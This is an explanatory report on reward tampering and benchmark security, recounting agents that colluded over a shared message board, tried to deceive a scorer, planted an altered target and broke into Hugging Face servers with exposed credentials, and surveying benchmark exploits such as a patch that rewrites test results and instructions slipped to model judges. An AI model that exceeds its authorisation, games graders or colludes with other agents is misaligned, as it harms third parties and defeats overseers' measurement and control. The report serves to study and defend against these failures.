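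Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand the message board's significance.

### Agents that already had the answer

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a flag. The instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block such work in order to measure the models' full ability.

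The fullest account of the agents' behaviour comes from two METR employees and a Redwood researcher, who spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July. About 1,200 of them found a new message board in the package store and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

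Most of the agents that sought help had tasks they could not solve. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets can't be broken through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Both figures could be right if some correct answers came by unintended routes. The unsolved tasks made up 93 percent of those discussed on the board.

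Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. They did not submit these flags because the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also examine the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

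Hundreds of agents attempted reward tampering, spending days looking for ways to deceive a check that did not exist. Some built versions of the targets that could be broken as intended and tried to get them loaded in place of the real ones. Others tried to interfere with the grading or falsify the evidence it would use. OpenAI confirmed that one agent had placed an altered target in the package store under a trusted name, but found no evidence that any test had loaded it. Wijk and colleagues saw no general method of fooling the scorer succeed in the period they studied, which ended on 13 July.

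A scorer usually runs after the agent has stopped, so the agent cannot watch it. Designers may not think of this as a protection, but the message board weakened it. Agents near the end of their budgets agreed on the board to leave behind small programs that would report on the scorer to the others, and some risked failing their own tasks to do so. One program revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. An agent can therefore learn from another agent's final submission if the two runs share anything that both can write to and read.

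### Why they attacked Hugging Face

The agents tried to get records of earlier ExploitGym runs, stored at Hugging Face, that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the public internet. The next day, it uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose the server's private data while processing it. The server was another confused deputy, because it used its own access on behalf of an outsider.

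Other agents reproduced the result and were soon running their own code on the company's servers. Of 533 agents active on the board at the time, more than 90 percent joined in. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons Wijk and colleagues could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

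Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind it. The first press accounts described a theft of answers. Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) reported that the agent had correctly inferred that Hugging Face held the test's "answer sheet". A week later, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass.

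Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. They had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifiers found an interest in the scorer or its code in 97 cases, and an interest in solutions or in records of other agents' runs in 89. When they had to choose a main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or records for about 30 percent.

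The percentages are not very reliable, because the investigators did not check the classifications closely. They also say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want another agent's records in order to learn about the scorer. But other evidence supports the conclusion too. The agents could already produce the correct flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal.

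OpenAI's technical report, which Wijk and colleagues did not see before it came out, still describes the agents as trying to find solutions online. Some agents clearly were, and they downloaded private files from CyberGym, a similar benchmark. So the early accounts were more incomplete than wrong. This matters for prevention because removing every answer key from Hugging Face would have frustrated an agent looking for answers, but most of these agents would still have had a reason to break in.

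In the transcripts, agents often acknowledged that they were going beyond the task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Such reservations very rarely changed what an agent did. The early coverage also underestimated what the agents understood. Fortune's article presented the AI as not knowing it was hacking.

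The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they found that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

OpenAI's review suggests that the behaviour came from training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library by testing inputs on a hidden copy. It exploited a flaw to obtain the hidden copy, submitted that as its own work and received a reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the training runs that produced the internal model. That model had also trained while the first message board was in use, and OpenAI thinks this probably made it more likely to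 come up with the idea of a message board. This resembles the spread of cheating in Anthropic's experiments, except that OpenAI had not set out to produce it.

### What the companies changed

Hugging Face closed the two flaws that had let the agents run code, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. OpenAI reported the flaws in Artifactory to JFrog and helped check the patches. These repairs were necessary, but they give little protection against agents that keep looking for new flaws, as the events of early July had already shown.

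OpenAI designed its larger changes on the assumption that some flaws will remain. It stopped running ExploitGym and removed Artifactory from its agents' research environment. High-risk code must now run in a virtual machine, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster of computers. Such code is also forbidden to reach the internet through another service, except for a controlled cache that some tasks need. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that agents can still reach, and is using its own models to search them for weaknesses.

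These controls are designed to work whether or not the agent cooperates. The cache has internet access, so it could also become a confused deputy, a service tricked into using its access on an agent's behalf. OpenAI limits which tasks may use the cache, and because the controls are in separate layers, one flaw in the cache should not be enough to give an agent unrestricted access.

OpenAI has also extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents discussed their plans, although OpenAI improved its detection methods after studying this incident. The alert on 27 June had not led to action. Under the new procedure, staff should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

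OpenAI sees some promise in the milder remedy of running agents with the instructions and software it gives its customers' agents. In preliminary tests, agents with this setup were over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems, a far larger effect than METR got from asking o3 not to cheat. But a hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven of 700 attackers, and in July a single agent found the credentials that the others used.

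## BenchJack: finding and repairing flaws in scoring software

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began using its own models to look for weaknesses in the services around them. Two months before the attack, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley had proposed a similar approach for *benchmarks*, the shared sets of tasks that developers use to compare models. Their paper, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, treats a benchmark as software that somebody should attack before any agent runs on it. Their tool, BenchJack, has a coding agent look for the highest score it can get without doing the tasks. They prefer this to monitoring agents for cheating, because monitoring only catches cheating after it happens, and several studies have found monitors unreliable.

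### Test results from a container the agent had changed

In SWE-bench, an agent receives a bug report from a public software project and must write a *patch*, a set of changes to the project's code. The scorer applies the patch inside a container and restores the original test files, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. It then runs the project's tests in the same container and reads the results from their output.

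But the scorer leaves alone any files that the patch adds. A patch can therefore add the settings file from Anthropic's 2025 experiments, which loads automatically and contains code that can rewrite each test's reported result. Wang and colleagues wrote a nine-line version. When they submitted it as the patch for every task in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of the benchmark, it passed all 500 without fixing any bugs.

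The designers had drawn the trust boundary around the test files, but a test result depends on everything in the process that produces it, including the agent's code. Whether tampering with that process changes the scoring rule or falsifies its input depends on what counts as part of the scorer, as with GenProg's answer file.

### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues reviewed earlier reports of cheating on benchmarks and sorted the causes into eight classes. Their classes do not separate tampering from gaming, but their examples make it possible to do so:

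| Flaw | Example | What it gives the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | SWE-bench Verified runs the agent's code and the tests in one container | Control over the score |
| Answers shipped with the test | NetArena, a test of network management, published 5,000 questions with their answers | Leaked answers |
| Code execution in the scorer | AgentBench, a mixed set of tasks, passed part of the agent's answer to a Python interpreter | Control over the score |
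| Instructions to a model judge | WebArena, a test of web browsing, pasted the agent's answer into the judge's prompt unmarked | Control over the score |
| Weak string matching | WebArena often accepted any answer that contained the right word or number, so a long list of guesses could pass | A weak check |
| Gaps in scoring logic | MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, did not treat an error during scoring as a failure | A weak check |
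| Trusting untrusted output | FrontierSWE, a set of long programming projects, read the reward from a file the agent could write | Control over the score |
| Excessive permissions | AgentBench gave a container administrator rights and access to the host's container manager | More damage from other flaws |

The model judge belongs with the tampering cases because its prompt contains the scoring rule. If nothing marks where the agent's answer begins and ends, the judge may follow instructions in the answer as if they were part of that rule. AgentBench is a real benchmark whose interpreter has the same flaw as the cleaning-robot example.

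The classes overlap, so the number of flaws in each depends partly on labelling. For example, Wang and colleagues list the SWE-bench flaw as an isolation failure in one place and as trusted output in another. Both labels fit, because the shared container is what makes the output untrustworthy.

They also turned the classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no questions for designers. Under one item, designers run an agent that returns empty answers and investigate any task it passes. This check would have caught the sorting test that GenProg passed with an empty list. Under another, reviewers consider what would happen if the agent controlled each input the scorer reads.

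### How an audit works

Going through the checklist by hand takes time for every new benchmark, so BenchJack automates the work in three stages:

1. **Reconnaissance.** The coding agent reads the benchmark's code. It finds the scoring functions, lists the tasks and maps each point where something the agent controls enters the scorer.
2. **Flaw scan.** It checks for each of the eight classes and records where each flaw is, how severe it is and which tasks it affects. Ordinary code-scanning tools help with flaws such as text run as code, but they are poor at finding errors of logic.
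3. **Exploit construction.** It writes a program that takes the place of an honest agent, runs the benchmark and revises the program to exploit more tasks.

The last stage exists because a score is easier to check than a claimed flaw. The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, without changing the benchmark's code first. It may use only the information and actions available to a model during a run. A separate pass checks that the exploit follows these rules.

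At least one exploit seems to rely on access that a real agent would not normally have. On WebArena, the program standing in for the agent's model also answered the requests meant for the judge, so it could approve its own answers. The WebArena result may therefore be too high for tasks that use a judge, though 335 of the 812 tasks rely on string matching alone.

A second coding agent uses the working exploit and the list of flaws to repair the benchmark's scoring software. BenchJack then audits the repaired version from scratch. These two steps repeat until BenchJack can no longer build an exploit or the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

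### What BenchJack broke and what the repairs held

BenchJack found 219 distinct flaws in ten benchmarks and reached near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were less common than some other kinds but caused much of the harm, because a single exploit could work on every task.

| Benchmark | Tasks exploited at first | Tasks exploited after one round of repairs |
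|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 (6%) |
| OSWorld (desktop software) | 369 of 369 | 29 (8%) |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 (15%) |
| SWE-bench Pro (longer programming tasks) | 731 of 731 | 171 (23%) |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 (69%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 (80%) |
| SkillsBench (coding skills) | 79 of 88 | 79 (90%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 241 of 241 | 228 (95%) |
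| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 (99%) |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 (100%) |

The repairs stopped nearly all of the original exploits, but when BenchJack audited the repaired versions, it found new routes. The share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. A designer who had only rerun the original exploits would have missed the new routes and concluded that all ten benchmarks were close to safe.

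After up to three rounds of repair, those four benchmarks were below 10 percent, with WebArena and OSWorld at zero. Three had started near 100 percent, the figure Wang and colleagues give for all four, but AgentBench had started at 33 percent because its worst flaw affected only the database tasks.

On WebArena and OSWorld, the exploits that survived the first round no longer tampered with anything. For example, OSWorld includes some impossible tasks, which an agent passes by declaring them impossible. The repair required three other actions before that declaration, so the new exploit was to wait three times and then declare the task impossible. Another round could fix a weak check like this without changing how the benchmark was built.

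### Why six benchmarks resisted repair

In most of the other six, the agent and the scorer shared a container or a process, so the agent could also interfere with the repair. On Terminal-Bench, the agent had administrator rights in the container where the tests later ran. The repair marked the start and end of the genuine test output with a secret random code, to stop the agent from forging results elsewhere. The new exploit replaced the program that ran the tests, so the forged result appeared between those marks.

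Some repairs also blocked too narrow a range of attacks. SkillsBench's repair deleted suspicious files below a certain size, so the next exploit used larger files. SWE-bench Verified's repair rejected patches that touched certain settings files, so the next exploit used an ordinary program file that the tests load. Wang and colleagues describe such flaws as design choices that should be undone rather than bugs that should be patched.

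The repair to SWE-bench Pro moved the program that interprets the test output outside the container, made the benchmark's files read-only and cut off the network. The share of exploitable tasks fell to 23 percent, compared with 80 percent for SWE-bench Verified. The 171 tasks that remained exploitable were all in Python projects, where the agent's code could still influence what the tests printed. None of the 465 tasks in other languages was exploitable.

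MLE-bench, by contrast, failed because its tasks reuse data from public competitions on the website Kaggle. The repair put the answers where the agent could not read them, but an agent with internet access could still match the test rows to labelled rows in the public copy. To prevent this, the benchmark would need new data or much more thorough anonymisation.

### Do agents use the flaws that auditors find?

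Wang and colleagues concede that they did not show leading models using these exploits in ordinary evaluations, and that some exploits may be hard for a model to construct. They reply that models have often cheated without being asked. In one of their examples, IQuest-Coder-V1 had a claimed score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench but had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. Such cases show that models will take an easy route, but they are weaker evidence that models would use the harder ones, which BenchJack found by reading the scorer's code.

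*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports fewer exploits from an audit in which three leading models were told to cheat but not shown the scorers. The models found a confirmed exploit for 47 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, or 53 percent, though agents in ordinary runs are not told to cheat.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 1,344 passing patches from public leaderboard submissions by five top models on DeepSWE, another programming benchmark. Model reviewers judged 12 of them, or 0.9 percent, to be wrong, although attacks had succeeded on 8 percent of the benchmark's tasks. Rajan calls the 0.9 percent a lower bound. Another study, TestJack, rejected 43.5 percent of passing DeepSWE runs, but it used different models and criteria, so it is still unsettled how often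 such flaws inflate real scores.

For training, a flaw that agents rarely exploit is still worth closing, because training can turn a rare accident into a habit.

BenchJack could also help someone cheat on a leaderboard or attack the computers that host a benchmark. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these risks but expect the tool to do more good than harm, because it gives designers a systematic way to find flaws first.

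### Wrong fixes that pass honest tests

Rajan studied tests that run as intended but accept a wrong patch, a problem that isolation does not fix. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a model tried to write patches that passed the tests without solving the task. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the correct fix on the same range of inputs, and counted the task as exploitable only if the two behaved differently.

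With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4 percent of the tasks were exploitable, compared with an average of 57.8 percent over three runs with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5. The tests were the same, so the exploitable share depends on the attacker as well as the benchmark. BenchJack's results presumably depend on its coding agent in the same way. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reported that the Berkeley team's attack agent scored 73 percent on OSWorld in April, and by the May paper BenchJack had exploited every task.

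An audit can also overcount exploits, because solving the problem is sometimes the shortest way to pass a test. The first version of Rajan's paper reported a rate of 28.6 percent, but on three of the 14 tasks behind that figure, the supposed exploits were the correct fix. The attackers in these runs could see the first 30 lines of that fix. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's rate fell to 32 percent, and nearly a third of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix.

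Rajan also audited data that developers had already used for training. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 recorded runs used to train an open coding model, each kept because its patch passed the tests. Of the 873 patches that Rajan ran beside the correct fix, 19.4 percent behaved differently in a case that the bug report described. A model reviewer judged most of these differences harmless or unclear, leaving 6.9 percent of the 873 patches as wrong fixes. In a second training set, R2E-Gym, the rate was 5.4 percent. One of the wrong patches checked for the random numbers that the tests used and looked up the expected answers in a table. No person checked the reviewer's judgements. Rajan also used a second model reviewer, and counting every patch that either reviewer rejected raises the SWE-smith rate to 10.5 percent.

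An auditor's findings also depend on the method. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which grades scientific results, an attacking agent failed on all 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then corrupted correct results in known ways, such as by scaling them or adding noise, and submitted them to 40 of the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results.

### Repairs that reject honest work

Repairs to a scorer should block cheating without rejecting honest solutions. Wang and colleagues report how many tasks remained exploitable after their repairs but not how many honest solutions still passed, and some of the repairs seem to penalise honest agents. One repair to MLE-bench requires a result to beat the gold-medal threshold instead of equalling it. In one competition, the threshold is the maximum score, so a perfect honest entry now gets silver. On OSWorld, an agent that immediately and correctly recognises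 an impossible task now has to take three pointless actions before saying so.

Rajan's results suggest that automatic repairs are often faulty. When a model wrote new tests to block known exploits, the correct fix failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. A model judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight exploitable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair. Rajan later accepted a new test only if the correct fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it. Under that rule, 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data received a working test.

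Zeng and colleagues built similar checks into their repair loop. They first moved each scorer to a separate sandbox and copied over only the files the task needed. One model then attacked the scorer and another repaired it, for up to 15 rounds. Every repair had to pass a review, accept known honest solutions and let a fresh agent solve the task. In one case, a repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but blocked a new honest one that needed an additional file, and the fresh agent exposed the mistake.

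The attacks and repairs came from GPT-5.6 Luna, a relatively weak model, which could read the scorer's code. Stronger models then tested the results. These are the rates per attempt for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that Luna could solve:

| State of the benchmark | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed | Attacks that succeed with the scorer's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
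| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Scorer in a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After the repair loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| After a repair loop without the checks on honest work | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |

Without the checks, the benchmark was somewhat harder to attack, but honest attempts passed far less often. With the checks, Zeng and colleagues kept nearly all the honest passes and still blocked most attacks by a model that could not see the scorer. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), an earlier study of such loops, reports a smaller drop on Terminal-Bench, where the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39 to 17 percent.

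The repairs worked less well against an attacker that could read the scorer's code (last column). Moving the scorer to a new sandbox hardly hindered this attacker, because the agent's files still had to enter that sandbox, where they could exploit a weak check or replace something the scorer used. The repair loop's first two rounds cut the success rate of these attacks by 19 percentage points, but its last five cut it by only 4. Much of the repaired benchmark's resistance therefore depends on the agent not seeing the scorer's code, and many benchmarks publish theirs.

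## Putting the scorer out of the agent's reach

Zeng and colleagues' repairs relied partly on keeping the scorer's code secret, a practice security engineers have warned against for about fifty years. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder argued that a protection mechanism should work even when its design is public, and that only small, replaceable items such as passwords should have to stay secret. By that standard, designers should assume the agent knows how the scorer works and make sure the agent still cannot change the score.

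### Rules from the 1970s

Saltzer and Schroeder's other design principles include *least privilege*, which means that every program has only the permissions its job requires. FrontierSWE broke this rule by letting the agent write to the file that held its reward. *Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every protected object. Masterjun needed only one missing check to exploit *Super Mario World*, at the point where the game looked up a sprite number.

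They also recommended refusing every action that no rule explicitly permits. A list of forbidden actions fails when an agent finds a harmful action that nobody listed, as happened when SWE-bench Verified's repair banned only certain settings files. Mistakes in a list of permitted actions are more likely to block something harmless, which somebody usually notices and complains about.

James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, described a *reference monitor*, a component that decides whether to allow each access a program requests. Programs must be unable to bypass the monitor or tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Lenat's protected code in Eurisko may have been safe from tampering, but heuristics could have bypassed it if they could still write names directly into the record of discoveries.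 For many AI tasks, the size requirement is the hardest to meet. A language model that judges the agent's work, for example, is far too large for anyone to analyse completely.

Engineers have come closest to meeting the third condition with seL4, a small kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that allocates memory and controls what each process can access. In 2009, seL4's developers completed a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code behave as a formal specification requires. Later proofs showed that seL4 enforces permissions, so a process without permission to write to another's memory cannot do so through any sequence of requests to the kernel.

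These proofs assume that the processor matches its model and that whoever configured the system assigned the permissions correctly. They do not rule out timing leaks or cover the programs that run on the kernel. If the cleaning robot's commands and its reward variable shared a process on seL4, the robot could still overwrite its score, because the kernel only controls what passes between processes. The kernel also would not stop a scorer from running harmful code that arrived over a permitted connection. Still, seL4 offers much stronger assurance than the Linux kernel that most containers share, which has tens of millions of lines of code and no comparable proof.

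### The cleaning robot, repaired

The cleaning robot's score was easy to change because its text went to an interpreter that also held the reward. Removing that one flaw would leave other routes to the score, so a careful designer would go through all of them:

| Route from the robot's text to its score | Measure that removes it |
|---|---|
| The interpreter runs any text as code | **Fixed commands:** a parser accepts only "sweep" and "move" with a direction, and nothing runs the text as code |
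| An argument is too long or has an unexpected value | **Checked arguments:** the parser limits the length of a line and accepts only four directions |
| The reward shares memory with the robot's commands | **A separate scorer:** another process, which the robot's process has no permission to change, computes and stores the reward |
| The robot alters the map that the scorer uses | **Read-only inputs:** the scorer keeps the original map, and the robot's process gets a copy |
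| The robot's process reports a false number of clean tiles | **Recomputation from raw results:** the scorer replays the accepted commands in its own copy of the room and adds up the points |
| The run crashes or produces no result | **Failure counted as zero:** only a complete, valid record can earn points |

These measures apply regardless of why the robot wrote a line. A run that consists only of the overwriting line now scores 0, because the parser rejects the line and the replayed room is still dirty. In the earlier group of eight runs, the overwriting run's advantage falls from +2.65 to −2.31 and the best honest run's rises from −0.37 to +1.21, so training now discourages the overwriting line and encourages good cleaning.

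The repaired program is also small enough to test thoroughly. The parser accepts five commands. If the room has 25 tiles, ten of them dirty at the start, there are 25 possible positions for the robot and 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible arrangements of dirt. That makes 25,600 states and 128,000 combinations of state and command, provided that the simulator stores nothing else. A computer can check them all in seconds. Nobody could check every state of *Super Mario World*, because its console's 128 kilobytes of working memory allow far too many.

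*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a scorer works when it measures results directly. The benchmark has agents repair faults in running business software. The scorer sends new traffic through the repaired system, and on many tasks restarts the affected service to see whether the repair lasts. In one experiment, an outside process made repair impossible by restoring the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the problem. The scorer marked all 11 as failures, whereas a scorer that relied on the agents' reports would have passed them. The agents were probably overconfident rather than dishonest, because each had made a test change that worked before the fault returned.

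Counting failures as zero can penalise an honest agent when the simulator breaks down. Rerunning every failed attempt would be fairer, but an agent that was doing badly could then crash the run to get another chance. Fu and colleagues reran an attempt only if the benchmark's equipment or the software running the agent had failed, a rule they set in advance. They also checked that, on each of the 20 tasks, a scripted correct repair passed and doing nothing failed. For the cleaning robot, the equivalent checks would be that a scripted run scores 10 and an idle run scores 0.

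### Experiments that vary the agent's access

The best evidence on these measures comes from experiments that change what agents can reach. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of two programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the written tasks. One version changed a single expected value in the tests, for example from 2, the correct answer, to 3. The other added a test that contradicted an existing one.

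The agents could read and edit the tests, but the prompt prohibited edits and told them to stop if a test was wrong. GPT-5 still cheated to pass 76 percent of the tasks based on SWE-bench when a test had one wrong value, and 54 percent when two tests conflicted. On the shorter LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong value, it passed 2.9 percent.

Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating on the SWE-bench tasks to almost zero. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from agents that had written their code to accommodate unexpected tests. But hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, perhaps partly because bug reports often leave out details that the tests check, such as the exact wording of an error message.

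Designers can hide the test cases and make the rest of the scorer public. This fits Saltzer and Schroeder's advice better than hiding the whole scorer, because a test case, like a password, is a small secret that the designer can replace after a leak.

When agents could read the tests but not change them, their honest performance recovered. The scorer enforced this by restoring the original tests before running them. Read-only access helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. On the tasks with conflicting tests, editing accounted for more than 79 percent of cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, some of which also work with read-only tests. For example, a program can recognise a particular test and return the expected answer, or count the test's calls and change its answer accordingly.

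Zhong and colleagues also tried measures that depend on the agent's cooperation, and the results varied widely between models. On LiveCodeBench tasks with conflicting tests, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85 percent of tasks with looser prompts. The strictest prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 1 percent, but o3's only to 33 percent. On the SWE-bench tasks, letting an agent stop and ask for a person reduced GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Restoring the tests, by contrast, prevents every model from gaining by editing them.

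In ImpossibleBench, no honest solution can pass. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks that they could complete honestly, such as finding records in a 50-megabyte log. The ordinary set-up imitated common practice, with grading scripts in the agent's workspace and files meant for the scorer beside the task's data. Thaman then tried four protective measures, first separately and then together:

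| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Change file names or add a one-time code in each run | 5.2% |
| Recompute intermediate results | 4.4% |
| Remove unneeded files and make inputs read-only | 4.1% |
| Run the grader outside the sandbox, protect its files and reject malformed output | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Agents completed 82.8 percent of tasks with all four of Thaman's measures and 83.2 percent with none, a difference well within chance. This is encouraging, because hiding the tests in ImpossibleBench had lowered honest performance. Hiding those tests removed information that could help with honest work, while Thaman's measures removed only shortcuts. In one unprotected run, for example, o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the scorer and copied them. When that file was missing, it searched the log and solved the task honestly.

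With all four measures in place, 0.8 percent of runs still had an exploit. If each measure had blocked its share of exploits independently of the others, the figure would have been about 1.3 percent. The difference suggests that the measures mostly covered different routes.

Part of the improvement comes from how Thaman counted exploits. An agent that read the scorer's files counted as exploiting the task, even if it also solved the task correctly. Removing those files therefore removed one kind of exploit but did not show that agents had become less willing to cheat. This is still a good result for a designer who wants to close the route whether or not agents cooperate. The exact rates are less certain, because the rates Thaman lists for individual models on standard tasks average 4.6 percent rather than the 6.5 percent baseline. The baseline probably covers a different set of runs.

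A low exploit rate on an easy task is also weak evidence that a route is closed. When Thaman made tasks harder but left the same shortcuts available, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8 percent. Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible because easier tasks in ImpossibleBench mostly have simpler code, which is also easier to cheat in.

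### Hidden, encrypted and hard-wired reward functions

Before language models could edit files, theorists had considered how to protect an agent's scoring rule. Roman Yampolskiy's *Utility Function Security in Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2014) surveyed the proposals. One group of proposals would make the reward function inaccessible by hiding it, encrypting it or building it into hardware.

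Hiding the reward function gives only temporary protection if the agent has permission to change it, because the agent may eventually find it. Encryption prevents the agent from reading the function, but the agent could still delete or replace it. To detect a replacement, the scorer would have to check a digital signature. The computer that calculates the reward also normally needs the decryption key, so an agent that controls that computer can look for the key there. If the agent doesn't control the computer, the function is already protected, and encryption adds less.

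A function built into hardware is much harder to change. In the earlier notation, the hardware fixes $\Theta_t$, so the agent cannot install a different rule. But the designer can't easily correct a mistake in the rule either. This is a serious drawback, because the boat race and many other cases began with a rule that seemed reasonable and turned out to be wrong.

None of these methods protects the information the scorer uses. Feldt's landing controllers would have received the same perfect scores from a hard-wired scorer, because the simulator would still have reported a force of zero. Yampolskiy concluded that the problem remained unsolved for sufficiently capable self-improving agents.

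### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed isolating the agent together with the person who scores it. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints a limited amount of text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has $m$ steps, numbered from 0, and ends early if the operator opens the door. At step $j$, BoMAI chooses the action that maximises the expected value of

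$$r_j + r_{j+1} + \dots + r_{m-1},$$

the rewards that remain in the current episode.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room. By then, the operator has given every reward that BoMAI tries to maximize, so gaining power outside the room and taking control of future rewards would not increase its total reward. In Africa and Ting's argument, by contrast, the agent benefits from tampering because it keeps collecting the maximum reward forever.

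BoMAI still has to learn that outside events do not affect its reward. A false theory in which they do might fit its experience just as well. Cohen and colleagues therefore bias BoMAI towards theories that need little computer memory. They assume that a theory needs more memory if it also keeps track of the outside world. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) offers experimental support for this assumption.

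BoMAI also provably earns at least as much reward as a human mentor eventually, if its set of possible theories includes the true one. The mentor takes over for some whole episodes, more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from them. These episodes become rarer as BoMAI learns.

Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it would have to simulate the entire world under a huge number of theories. The safety guarantee applies only in the long run, so it gives little assurance about early episodes. Cohen and colleagues hope that designers can add the sealed room and the short horizon to practical agents later.

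"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" argues that even an all-knowing BoMAI would keep doing its task instead of seizing control of its reward. The argument is less convincing for the operator inside the room, who does the scoring. BoMAI could use its text to flatter, deceive or frighten the operator into typing 1 at every step, and all of those rewards would count. The design removes a reason to seek power outside the room, but it doesn't make the operator's judgement reliable.

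Training a practical agent in short episodes also does not guarantee that it will care only about the current one. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents used the end of their own runs to gather information for others, which could not have raised their own scores.

### Can isolation keep up with more capable agents?

Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolation or encryption will hold indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. They also point out that judging any substantial real-world task takes a complex mechanism, which the agent might influence. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues went further and argued that no designer can close every loophole in how an agent receives reward, because an advanced agent could gain power over the people who provide it.

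This objection is strong because a scorer has to take in some information about the agent's work. The cleaning robot's scorer takes in a list of commands, each of which is one of five possible lines. To score a program or a repaired computer system, the scorer may have to run what the agent made, which makes it much harder to keep the scorer small enough to meet Anderson's third condition.

An early version of Incident-Arena shows how a separate scorer can fail. The scorer ran in its own *pod*, a group of containers with its own network address. (In the published version, all of a run's pods share one virtual machine, so they are less separate than two physical computers.) Claude Opus 5 could run its own code in the scorer's pod because the pod accepted data from the model in a format that can contain code, and unpacked it automatically.

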